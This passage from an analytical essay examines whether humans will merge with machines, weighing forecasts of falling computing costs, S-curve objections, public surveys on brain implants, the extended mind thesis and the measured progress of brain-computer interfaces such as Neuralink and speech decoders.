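Here ℰ is the error in the logarithm of cost, K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to make the forecast. The first τ in the brackets comes from future shocks and would remain even if forecasters knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m arises because forecasters must estimate the drift from limited data, and a small mistake in a yearly rate compounds. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K as well, and it is close to 1 unless m is small.

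Transistors make a good worked example because their cost fell at nearly the pace Kurzweil gives for computing. In Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data, the drift is −0.50, which means the cost halved every seventeen months, and the typical size of a shock is 0.24. There are 37 yearly changes, so for a forecast twenty years ahead the brackets contain 20 + 400/37, or about 30.8. Multiplying this by the fraction, 36/34, gives 32.6. The square root of 32.6 is 5.7, and multiplying that by 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.37 in the logarithm. The forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction.

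A 95% range is wider:

| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0- to 2.7-fold |
| 10 | 150-fold | 26- to 840-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 1,500- to 330,000-fold |

These ranges assume that each year's shock is independent, but Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Applying their estimate of this effect for transistors widens the twenty-year range to between about 1,000-fold and 500,000-fold.

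The range in the table is wide, but when growth is exponential, a large error in quantity amounts to a fairly modest delay. At the low end of the range, a dollar would buy as much computing after twenty years as it would after fourteen or fifteen in the central forecast.

The formula has also done well in tests. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies from successive dates in the past and compared the results with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicted, once it allowed for runs of good and bad years. The test included some technologies whose trends had changed abruptly.

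A review of the field, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), describes two further tests. In one, researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and every count for the next four years was within the predicted range. In the other, which covered six energy technologies, costs mostly fell faster than any of the forecasting methods had predicted.

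Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their method therefore helps to project a cost that is already falling, but it doesn't show that the cost of a new device will start to fall. Their tests also cover forecasts only up to twenty years ahead. From now, that reaches just past Kurzweil's date of 2045, but not the 2070s, when his own recent figures predict the computing power he once expected by 2045.

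Farmer and Lafond also note that studies of computers over very long periods have found faster-than-exponential improvement, which suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. This gives some historical support to Kurzweil's claim that doubling times shrink, although none of the recent series above has a shorter doubling time than the one year he reported for 2001.

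### S-curves and the price of each doubling

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that no natural growth process stays exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that growth follows an S-curve,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what has already happened and to what remains, so it starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again near the ceiling. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. US oil production fooled observers in this way for the better part of a century. An exponential fitted cumulative output about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951, and then the two came apart.

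Modis also tries to estimate how much growth is left. By the time an exponential exceeds its S-curve by 15%, the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, so it can rise only about sevenfold more. He adds that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its ceiling. On this reasoning, any trend that is already transforming society has at most a tenfold rise ahead of it. He estimated that Moore's law in 2012 had at most an eightfold rise left.

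The one-tenth rule is the weak point in Modis's argument. He supports it with a few historical cases and the example of tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat until the seedlings reach about a tenth of their full height. Computing had already changed a great deal of daily life by 2012, and it kept getting cheaper. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Modis was counting transistors per processor, so this doesn't directly refute his forecast, but it shows that price-performance didn't hit a ceiling like the one he expected for transistors.

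According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but holds that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, and that any final ceiling lies too far beyond the Singularity to matter in practice. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't establish when that will happen, because we can't determine a curve's ceiling from data on its early part.

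Kurzweil's reply isn't fully established either. Recent gains have come from better chip designs, denser transistors and less precise arithmetic. These all still rely on integrated circuits, the latest of the five ways of building computers that he lists, and no sixth has taken over yet.

A stronger reason to expect a slowdown is that each doubling has required more research than the last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He cites a study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because companies devoted far more people and money to it. The research effort needed to maintain the same pace doubled about every ten years. If that continues, maintaining it two decades from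 now would take around four times as much research as today.

This finding conflicts with part of the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in semiconductors has been harder to achieve than the last, and growing budgets have hidden the added difficulty. Thorstad considers this unsustainable, and reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, while most of the others think it already has. AI could relieve the shortage of researchers by doing much of the chip research, as both Kurzweil and Altman expect, but it would have to improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the work.

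Even so, cheaper computing is the best-supported premise in the argument for merger. Independent groups have measured it for decades, and forecasters have tested their methods over roughly the relevant period. At the slowest rate in the first table, a dollar would still buy about a hundred times as much computing in twenty years as it does now. Kurzweil's figure is 33,000 times, and the difference greatly changes any predicted date that depends on a fixed amount of computation. The difference matters much less to whether people could afford the computing for a brain link, because the price of AI output is falling faster than the price of chips. Expensive computing is unlikely to be the main reason if merger doesn't happen.

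## Have spreading devices brought people closer to joining with machines?

Billions of people now carry a computer and hundreds of millions wear one, but hardly anyone has had one implanted without a medical reason. Kurzweil's argument depends on people getting such implants, which he treats as just one more stage in the shrinking of computers.

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Microsoft researchers Bell and Gray (1997) explained how falling prices might bring people closer to joining with machines. Complete computer systems were getting about 20% cheaper each year, so a given machine cost about a tenth as much after ten years. At that price, a new class of computer could find new buyers and uses, as minicomputers, workstations and personal computers each had. Bell and Gray expected single-chip computers to follow, built into phones, light switches and walls. For 2025 they forecast a "Body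 Net" with "implanted sensors and effectors for virtually every part of a body."

The forecast did well for devices that people carry or wear. By 2025 people were talking to their phones, wearing sensors on their wrists and buying glasses with built-in displays, but implants had gone to medical patients rather than ordinary consumers. Bell and Gray had identified the likely obstacle when they wrote that the only limits would be in connecting computers to the physical world.

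### Where adoption stops

The table gives rough worldwide numbers. The magazine Works in Progress counts several dozen recipients of brain-computer interfaces, mostly people with severe paralysis or loss of speech.

| Device | Users, in round numbers | Who they mostly are |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | Several billion | General public |
| AI chatbot | More than a billion | General public |
| Smartwatch | Hundreds of millions | General public |
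| Smart glasses | Millions | General public |
| Pacemaker | Millions | People with heart-rhythm disorders |
| Cochlear implant | About a million | People with severe hearing loss |
| Deep brain stimulator | Hundreds of thousands | People with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders |
| Implanted brain-computer interface | Several dozen | People with paralysis or speech loss |
| Brain implant for enhancement | None on sale | |

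Hundreds of millions of healthy people wear smartwatches, but almost none have electronic implants. Surgeons fitted the first pacemaker in 1958, and computing has since become billions of times cheaper, yet pacemakers still go only to people whose hearts need them. The number of people with an implant depends mainly on how many have the disease it treats and can get treatment.

Implants have mostly gone to people with medical conditions, but this is weaker evidence against merger than it looks. A pacemaker does not help a healthy heart, and a cochlear implant gives poorer hearing than a healthy ear. Nobody has been able to offer healthy people a brain implant that would make them cleverer, so they have never had the chance to turn one down.

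People do accept other objects in their bodies. Well over a hundred million women use a contraceptive coil or implant. But a clinician can fit one in minutes and take it out again, and it prevents pregnancy, which a device in a pocket can't do.

The hand chip is the nearest thing to a move from worn devices to implants. A few thousand people, many of them in Sweden, have had a chip the size of a grain of rice injected into the hand to open doors or carry train tickets. The chip doesn't connect to the nerves. It does little that a card or phone can't, which probably explains why so few people have one.

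Far more Europeans say they are open to having a chip implanted than have one, even counting only those who set no conditions. In a European survey quoted in Security Boulevard's *Will 2026 See a ChatGPT Moment for Microchip Implants* (2026), 51% of respondents said they would consider paying with a chip in the hand. That total includes 23% who would want proof of medical safety and 8% who would want guaranteed privacy. The remaining 20% were comfortable with the idea as it stood.

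Meanwhile, AI has spread without having to be implanted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. That was nearly double the share who had used a personal computer three years after its introduction. By late 2025, 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. Over roughly the same years, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% to 50%, so people can adopt a technology while growing warier of it.

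### Does a phone already count as part of the mind?

Altman claims that the merge has already begun, treating this kind of dependence as an early stage of union. The best philosophical support for this view is the extended mind thesis, Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that objects outside the head can literally be part of a person's thinking.

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples comes from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. They also imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They thought the implant's work would clearly count as thinking. But the button does the same job for the player and differs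 mainly in being outside the skull. They argued that anyone who rules it out for that reason is assuming the point in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, remembers the address and walks there. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

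They didn't think every tool qualifies. Otto's notebook does because of four features:

- He relies on it constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically trusts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave four criteria for counting information stored outside the head as part of a person's beliefs. They were unsure whether the fourth, that the person had consciously endorsed the information in the past, was necessary. They also doubted that the internet would meet the criteria, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

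By this standard, a phone's address book is a good candidate, but a chatbot is a poor one. Chatbots make mistakes, so a sensible user checks their answers, and Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended." A user who believes every answer comes closer to Otto, so careless use, oddly, brings a person nearer to merging than careful use does. Even then, most of what a chatbot tells people is new to them, so the chatbot would fail the fourth condition, if that condition counts.

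Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's looser idea of an "AI extender," which doesn't require automatic trust. Clark is more sympathetic to the comparison. In 2025 he and two colleagues argued that language models that look things up in a store of documents have a structure that resembles an extended mind.

Clark and Chalmers also observed that taking away the outside part of such a system lowers its performance, much as removing part of the brain would. Some evidence suggests that taking away AI can have this effect. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of nineteen experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. But the patients in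 the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' skill didn't clearly decline. Research on older tools also gives reason for doubt, since reviews of classroom studies found that using calculators improved students' skills.

The usual objection to the thesis is that it is too broad. Hudson, in a reply to Altman, compares relying on technology to measuring a gap with a laser instead of a tape, and writes that if tool use counts as merging, the merge "has already started in crows." The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that connecting an object to a thinker doesn't make it part of the thinker, and that a mathematician's pencil, for example, doesn't think that two and two make four.

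Clark replies that an object must play the right role in guiding what the person does, not just be connected to them. A crow's stick doesn't store any of the crow's beliefs, and nobody depends on a laser measure the way Otto depends on his notebook. The fact that a notebook doesn't think by itself is no objection, because a single brain region doesn't either.

This is a fair defense of the thesis, but it gives little support to the prediction of merger. Otto's notebook is paper, so this kind of union is about as old as writing and doesn't depend on computing getting cheaper. And if it doesn't matter whether a useful device is inside or outside the skull, people who already think with their phones have less reason to have a device implanted. The thesis therefore supports loose merger well but weakens the case for expecting physical merger.

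### What people say about brain implants

The most detailed survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), which reports Americans' answers from 2021. In it, 20% said they would want a computer chip implant that let them process information better, and 78% said they wouldn't. In 2016, Pew had asked more than 4,000 Americans about a chip that would greatly improve their ability to concentrate and process information. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 32% said they would want it and 66% said they wouldn't.

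The two questions were worded slightly differently, which may explain part of the fall from 32% to 20%. But if living with digital devices made people more willing to get implants, the percentage should have risen over those five years.

YouGov's *Computer chip technology* (2024) asked adults in 17 markets whether they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology reached the commercial stage. Overall, 20% said they would. The survey interviewed 500 to 2,002 people in each market online in February 2024, shortly after Neuralink announced its first human implant.

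| Group | Would consider a brain chip |
|---|---|
| India (urban sample) | 38% |
| Indonesia (online sample) | 35% |
| United Arab Emirates | 35% |
| Italy | 20% |
| Poland | 20% |
| United States | 11% |
| Great Britain | 11% |
| Men, all markets | 25% |
| Women, all markets | 15% |

The American figure is about half of Pew's, even though considering an implant is less of a commitment than wanting one. Pew mentioned a promised benefit in its question, unlike YouGov, which may explain much of the difference. A vaguer question can produce much higher numbers. Gadgets 360's *The Future Is Cyborg* reports a survey for the security company Kaspersky in which nearly two thirds of people in leading Western European countries said they would consider augmentation, which can include much more than brain surgery.

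People's answers also depend heavily on what the implant is for. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Responses to proposed uses of computer chip implants in the brain* (2024) gives the answers of 5,107 people in the 2021 Pew survey:

| Proposed use of a brain chip | Favor | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people who are paralyzed to move | 77% | 8% | 14% |
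| Treating age-related mental decline | 64% | 13% | 21% |
| Turning thoughts into text on a screen | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |

Searching by thought is the closest of these to what Kurzweil predicts, and it is the least popular. So even strong approval of medical implants shouldn't be taken as approval of merging with machines.

News coverage has sometimes overstated public interest in brain chips. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported that six in ten Americans would consider a brain chip if they could turn it off or on. But 59% had told Pew only that an off switch would make widespread use of the chips more acceptable to them, which someone can believe without wanting a chip.

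These opinions may change, because few people have thought much about the subject. Only 5% of Pew's respondents had heard a lot about the idea, and 32% had heard a little. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, a more recent survey of 1,142 people, found that 30% knew of brain-computer interfaces. In Pew's survey, 19% of those who had heard of brain chips for enhancement thought them good for society, compared with 13% of Americans overall. The two groups were about equally likely to think them bad.

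Generational change may not make much difference to demand for implants. After Pew controlled for religious commitment, education and gender, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want one. Social pressure could matter more. Six in ten Americans thought that if brain chips became widespread, most people would feel pressured to get one. If they are right, early adopters could draw in people who would now refuse.

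### Vogels's case against surgery

In *Tech predictions for 2027 and beyond*, Amazon's chief technology officer, Vogels (2026), cites the YouGov survey to argue that most healthy people would refuse brain surgery that offered only quicker control of a computer. He concludes that the interfaces most people use will have to work from outside the skull, and he expects such interfaces to be part of daily life by the end of the decade.

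Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026) presents brain interfaces as the next step after the keyboard, the mouse, touch and then voice. These earlier methods require people to turn what they want into a physical action that a machine can read. A brain interface would skip that step. It would at first replace keyboards, controllers and voice commands, but Vogels is more excited about interfaces that could improve memory, judgment and creativity.

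His point about surgery is persuasive for the use he describes. A healthy person can already type, tap or speak, so the operation would have to be worth the seconds it saved. The point is less persuasive against an implant that did something no outside device could do. The YouGov question didn't say what the chip would be for, so it can't show how many people would accept surgery for, say, a much better memory.

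The survey also doesn't show that low demand is the main obstacle at present. Even 11% of American adults is nearly 30 million people, while only a few dozen people have an implanted brain-computer interface. If one in a hundred of those willing to consider an implant got one, a company would have about 300,000 customers in the United States alone, which would be a large business but far short of humans merging with machines.

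The forecast that non-invasive devices will soon be in daily use has weaker support. Inside BCI notes that Vogels's main technical example, a Meta system that decodes typing, needs a scanner in a shielded room, and that none of the research he cites has improved anyone's memory or judgment. Amazon sells voice assistants and other consumer devices, so it has an interest in whatever interface comes after voice, although the post announces no such product.

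Avoiding surgery wouldn't remove all of the public's reluctance. In the Pew survey, 53% said brain chips would be more acceptable if they could be put in place without surgery, but 36% said it would make no difference. If Vogels is right about the first everyday uses, millions of people could wear a brain interface without merging with machines, because they would just be using a new way to send commands to a computer.

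### When people change their minds

People have often come to accept medical technologies they first resisted. In vitro fertilization (IVF) met strong moral opposition before the first birth in 1978, and more than ten million children have been born through it since. Laser eye surgery also once sounded reckless. In Discover's *The Myth of Mind Control*, Alan Rudolf, who formerly ran the brain-machine research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says he doesn't expect anyone to put electrodes into healthy people soon. But he adds that twenty years earlier "no one thought we'd put a laser in the eye."

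These cases show that surveys taken before a technology works poorly predict what people will do once it is safe and their friends have tried it. The cases are less useful for predicting whether people will adopt brain implants, because IVF gives people a child they might not otherwise have, and most of them use it because of a medical problem. A brain implant would need to offer healthy people a comparable benefit.

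Laser eye surgery is a closer match for brain implants, since glasses already correct sight from outside the body. The operation takes minutes, costs a few thousand dollars and leaves no device behind. Yet most people who need their sight corrected still wear glasses or contact lenses. If brain implants followed the same course, they could become safe, ordinary and popular while most people kept using external devices.

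### Cheap chips and expensive surgery

Cheaper electronics can put phones within reach of almost everyone because electronics make up much of a phone's price. With an implant, the buyer also pays for a surgical team, an operating room, scans, fitting and years of follow-up. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a foresight group in the Canadian government, says implanted neurotechnology has hardly spread beyond medicine because it is expensive and requires surgery.

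In the United States, a cochlear implant typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, including surgery and fitting. Suppose a brain implant cost $50,000 in total, including $500 for its chips. If chips became a thousand times cheaper, the total would fall by $499.50, or about 1%. To make the implant affordable to most people, companies would have to make the surgery and care cheaper. Robots might eventually do this, as lasers did for eye surgery, but that would depend on progress in surgery as well as in computing.

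Faster chips don't shorten clinical trials either. Researchers have to wait five years to find out whether an implant is safe in the brain for five years, and by then its electronics are out of date. At Kurzweil's doubling time, a dollar would buy about 13 times as much computation after five years. Replacing an old implant may require another operation, while a phone can be replaced in an afternoon, so rapid progress in computing is a reason to keep the computer outside the body. Kurzweil's design partly avoids this problem by leaving most of the computing in the cloud, but the parts in the brain would still wear out or become outdated.

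Regulators also judge an implant differently when its user is healthy. American law treats a product as a medical device if it is meant to treat disease or to affect the structure or function of the body, so a brain implant would need approval even if it treated no disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk. A person who can't speak may gain enough from an implant to justify the risk of bleeding or infection from opening the skull, but that risk is much harder to justify for someone who wants to search the web faster.

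The European Union has separate rules for certain products without a medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. Such a product must present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of health protection. Its maker can't justify a risk by citing a medical benefit.

In the Pew survey, 83% of Americans wanted enhancement implants to be tested to a higher standard than medical devices, while 13% thought the existing standard was enough. Healthy buyers would probably also have to pay for the implants themselves, since insurers and public health systems generally cover treatment rather than enhancement.

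Off-label use could get around some of these obstacles. American doctors may generally use an approved device for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed, so an implant approved for patients could later reach healthy people without separate approval for enhancement. By then, patients and their insurers would have paid for much of the early development. This is the most realistic version of Kurzweil's small steps, but it works only if medical implants become good enough to offer a healthy brain something it lacks.

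## Do brain interfaces improve as fast as computers?

Cheaper computing directly improves the software in a brain interface, but the part that touches the brain has improved several times more slowly than computers have. Kurzweil's argument depends on progress in both, and he expects devices in the brain to double in capability about every year.

### How an interface works

An interface that reads from the brain has a sensor, electronics that digitize the sensor's signal, a decoder that interprets it, and an output such as a cursor or a voice.

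Neurons communicate through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode inside the cortex can pick up spikes from the few neurons around it. An electrode on the brain's surface records the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, and one on the scalp records the combined activity of far more, blurred by the skull. The electrode's position therefore limits how much detail the decoder receives.

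Silverman describes how Neuralink's R1 robot inserts threads into the cortex. The N1 implant in the skull amplifies and digitizes the voltages from the threads and sends the data out wirelessly.

The decoder has to learn what the signals mean. In a speech interface, the user first tries to say sentences already stored in the computer, and the decoder learns which patterns of brain activity go with which sounds. Most systems then work in two stages (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025). The first turns brain activity into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and the second uses a language model to assemble the phonemes into likely sentences. Zhang and colleagues built a system that does both together, so training can improve the whole system at once.

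### What better software can and can't fix

Researchers can measure progress in decoding by running new software on old recordings, which keeps the electrodes and the data the same. One public benchmark uses recordings from a single participant who was trying to speak, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The previous single-stage system got 24.69% of the words wrong. Zhang and colleagues' system got 15.67% wrong, or 10.22% when several versions of it were combined, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

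The gain may be smaller in real conversation. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) points out that the test sentences come from Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations, so large language models may have seen them in training.

Software also can't recover information that the sensor didn't pick up. Researchers at Meta and two French institutions trained a model, Brain2Qwerty, to use healthy volunteers' brain activity to work out what they were typing. 张 (2026), in *脑机接口技术借AI实现脑活动转文字*, reports that the model got an average of 29% of characters wrong with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 65% wrong with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. For the best participants, the MEG error rate was 18%.

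MEG does better largely because magnetic fields pass through the skull with little distortion. But the MEG scanner needs a shielded room, while an EEG cap is cheap and portable. The volunteers also typed on a real keyboard, so the results don't show how well the method would work for someone who can't move or who only thinks about the words.

Implants get around the skull, but they have to survive in living tissue. The brain moves slightly inside the head and tends to form scar tissue around foreign objects. Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, had his operation in January 2024, and within weeks most of the threads had pulled out of his brain. Neuralink rewrote its software to make better use of the electrodes that still worked, and his cursor control became better than before. The software couldn't put the threads back, so Neuralink changed its surgical procedure for the next participant.

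An implant can also remain in the body after the company that supports it has closed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes retinal implants that stimulated the eye's surviving nerve cells with signals from a video camera. The patients remained legally blind, and the hardware stayed in their eyes after the main companies went out of business. A newer implant has helped some people with damaged central vision read letters again. Still, anyone considering an implant for convenience has reason to ask who will maintain it in twenty years.

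### The trend in recorded neurons

The longest record of progress in sensors tracks how many neurons researchers can record at once. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the largest number recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) recounts their forecast that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within fifteen years. The forecast proved right, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine in animals.

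Later studies mostly find somewhat faster growth. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues judged that the original trend had held for electrodes. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) argued that growth had sped up, and Stevenson's re-analysis in response gave doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimated a doubling time of 5.2 years from recordings made after 1990. It also cites a newer figure of 6 years from Stevenson, although the Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about 7 years.

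A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so these rates lead to very different waits:

| What is growing | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar (Kurzweil) | 16 months | 13 years |
| Neurons recorded with light (*NeuroAI for AI Safety*) | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| Performance per dollar spent on AI chips (Epoch AI) | 21 months | 17 years |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes (*NeuroAI for AI Safety*) | 5.2 years | 52 years |
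| Neurons recorded with electrodes (Stevenson and Kording) | 7.4 years | 74 years |

At Kurzweil's rate, computing becomes a thousand times cheaper in thirteen years. Over the same period, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes would grow about three and a half times at the 2011 rate, or sixfold at the faster one. This is strong evidence against assuming that devices in the brain double every year because computers do.

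Recording with light is the exception. In calcium imaging, the usual method, neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope films them. The number of neurons recorded this way has doubled about every nineteen months, nearly as fast as computing has become cheaper. But the method tracks spikes more slowly than electrodes do, and light doesn't travel far through brain tissue. Researchers have filmed the whole brain in small transparent animals such as young zebrafish, but they are orders of magnitude away from recording a sizable fraction of a mammal's brain. Using the method in people would also normally require genetically altering their neurons.

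One of Neuralink's ideas might avoid that last problem. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that would be grown in a laboratory and laid on the surface of the cortex. These neurons would grow connections into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would send signals back. Such a device might displace less tissue than threads do, and its capacity might grow at closer to the pace of optical recording. It is not yet a product, and implanting living cells would raise safety problems of its own.

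### Why more channels don't guarantee a better interface

The number of channels, or separate data streams from a device, can jump well ahead of the long trend because manufacturers can borrow methods from the chip industry. The clearest example is Neuropixels, a silicon probe used mainly in animals. It has thousands of tiny recording sites along thin shanks, with amplifiers and switches built into the probe. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* used it. One design like this can produce years' worth of growth at once, so a tenfold increase announced by a company wouldn't show that the next one will come as quickly.

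Counts of recording sites, channels and neurons measure different things. Researchers have recorded from more than 6,000 sites in one mouse with two Neuropixels probes, but each probe has only hundreds of channels, so it reads that many sites at a time and switches between them. Each site picks up several neurons, and each neuron usually appears at several neighboring sites, so software has to separate the neurons' signals afterwards. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that as methods multiplied, "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things. The count in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* doesn't account for how clean the signals are.

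Each extra neuron recorded also tends to add less information than the last. Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of others. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so going from 100 neurons to 200 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They expected this improvement to level off once a recording included most of the neurons that mattered. If decoding a person's intentions follows a similar pattern, exponential growth in channels would bring only linear gains.

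Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much data the hardware can record, how much of it a computer can decode, and how much the user can choose and confirm as what they mean to say. For example, Paradromics (2026), an American implant company, reports that its device exceeded 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) The company measured this by playing sounds to sheep and decoding which ones they had heard. The result shows that the device picks up a lot of information from the brain, but not how fast a person could communicate with it.

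### What implants could do by late 2026

Designs vary widely, and the ones with the most channels haven't reached patients first.

| Device | Where its sensor sits | Channels | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Threads in the cortex | 1,024 in the first human implants | More than 30 participants; still experimental |
| Paradromics Connexus | Electrodes in the cortex | 421 | FDA permission for a first long-term trial in 2025 |
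| UC Davis speech implant | Electrodes in the cortex | 256 | One man with ALS, over two years of home use |
| Synchron Stentrode | A blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 16 | Ten people in its first two trials |
| Neuracle NEO | On the membrane that covers the brain | 8 | Approved for clinical use in China |

China's regulator approved NEO, made by the Chinese company Neuracle, in March 2026. In *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, Chu calls it the world's first invasive BCI system cleared for clinical use. It helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects by controlling a powered glove. Its eight electrodes don't enter the brain, which lowers the risk. Opening and closing a hand also requires far less information than speech.

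Neuralink is at an earlier regulatory stage in the United States. In November 2026 the FDA allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to support an application for approval (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The company didn't say how many people would take part or when the trial would end, and a successful trial wouldn't automatically allow it to sell the device.

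Speech interfaces have improved quickly. Each row below describes one person, so differences between people may explain some of the progress.

| Year | Sensor | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | On the brain's surface | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| 2023 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| 2023 | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | 78 | 26% |
| 2024 | In the cortex | 125,000 | 32, in conversation | 2.5%, in tests |

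*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) gives the 2021 result and the faster one from 2023. Speed rose fivefold in the roughly two years between them, which is faster than Kurzweil's rate for computing. This pace can't last if the goal is to restore speech, because the fastest system in the table is about one doubling away from 160 words per minute, which Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable rate for a narrator. The 2024 system, from UC Davis, was slower than the two from 2023 but made about a tenth as many errors, and accuracy mattered more than speed to the man who relied on it.

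Newer systems also produce a voice directly. In a 2026 preprint listed in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, listeners misheard 5.24% of the words one system generated. The researchers tested it on earlier recordings, so the participant wasn't using it live.

Cursor control with a brain implant has come close to what an ordinary mouse can do. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second in a game of clicking on squares in a grid, while its engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. A non-invasive device did far worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, its users reached between 0.32 and 0.47 bits per second, against 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. The two tests measure throughput differently, but the mouse was faster in both. An implant that nearly matches a mouse can greatly help a paralyzed person, but healthy people can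 already use a mouse and have no reason to have surgery for this.

Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, hopes to get the detail of an implant from much less invasive hardware. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a report that it raised $252 million in its first major funding round. The company plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information with ultrasound, and avoid putting implants into brain tissue. Ultrasound reaches deeper than light and covers more of the brain than a patch of electrodes.

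The skull weakens and distorts ultrasound, and existing systems mostly detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more. Molecules that respond to neural activity and show up on ultrasound might give a faster signal, but they would have to reach the right cells and be safe there for years. OpenAI expects AI to help by interpreting "limited and noisy signals." This is a reasonable use of cheap computing, but Brain2Qwerty's results with EEG show that signal quality still matters a lot.

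### How much of the output comes from the user?

Language models make the progress of brain interfaces hard to judge, because they can improve the text on the screen even if the signal from the brain stays the same. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) notes that a fluent sentence may be partly the model's guess. The review recommends calling the result "co-expression" instead of transcription if the model paraphrases or predicts how a sentence will continue.

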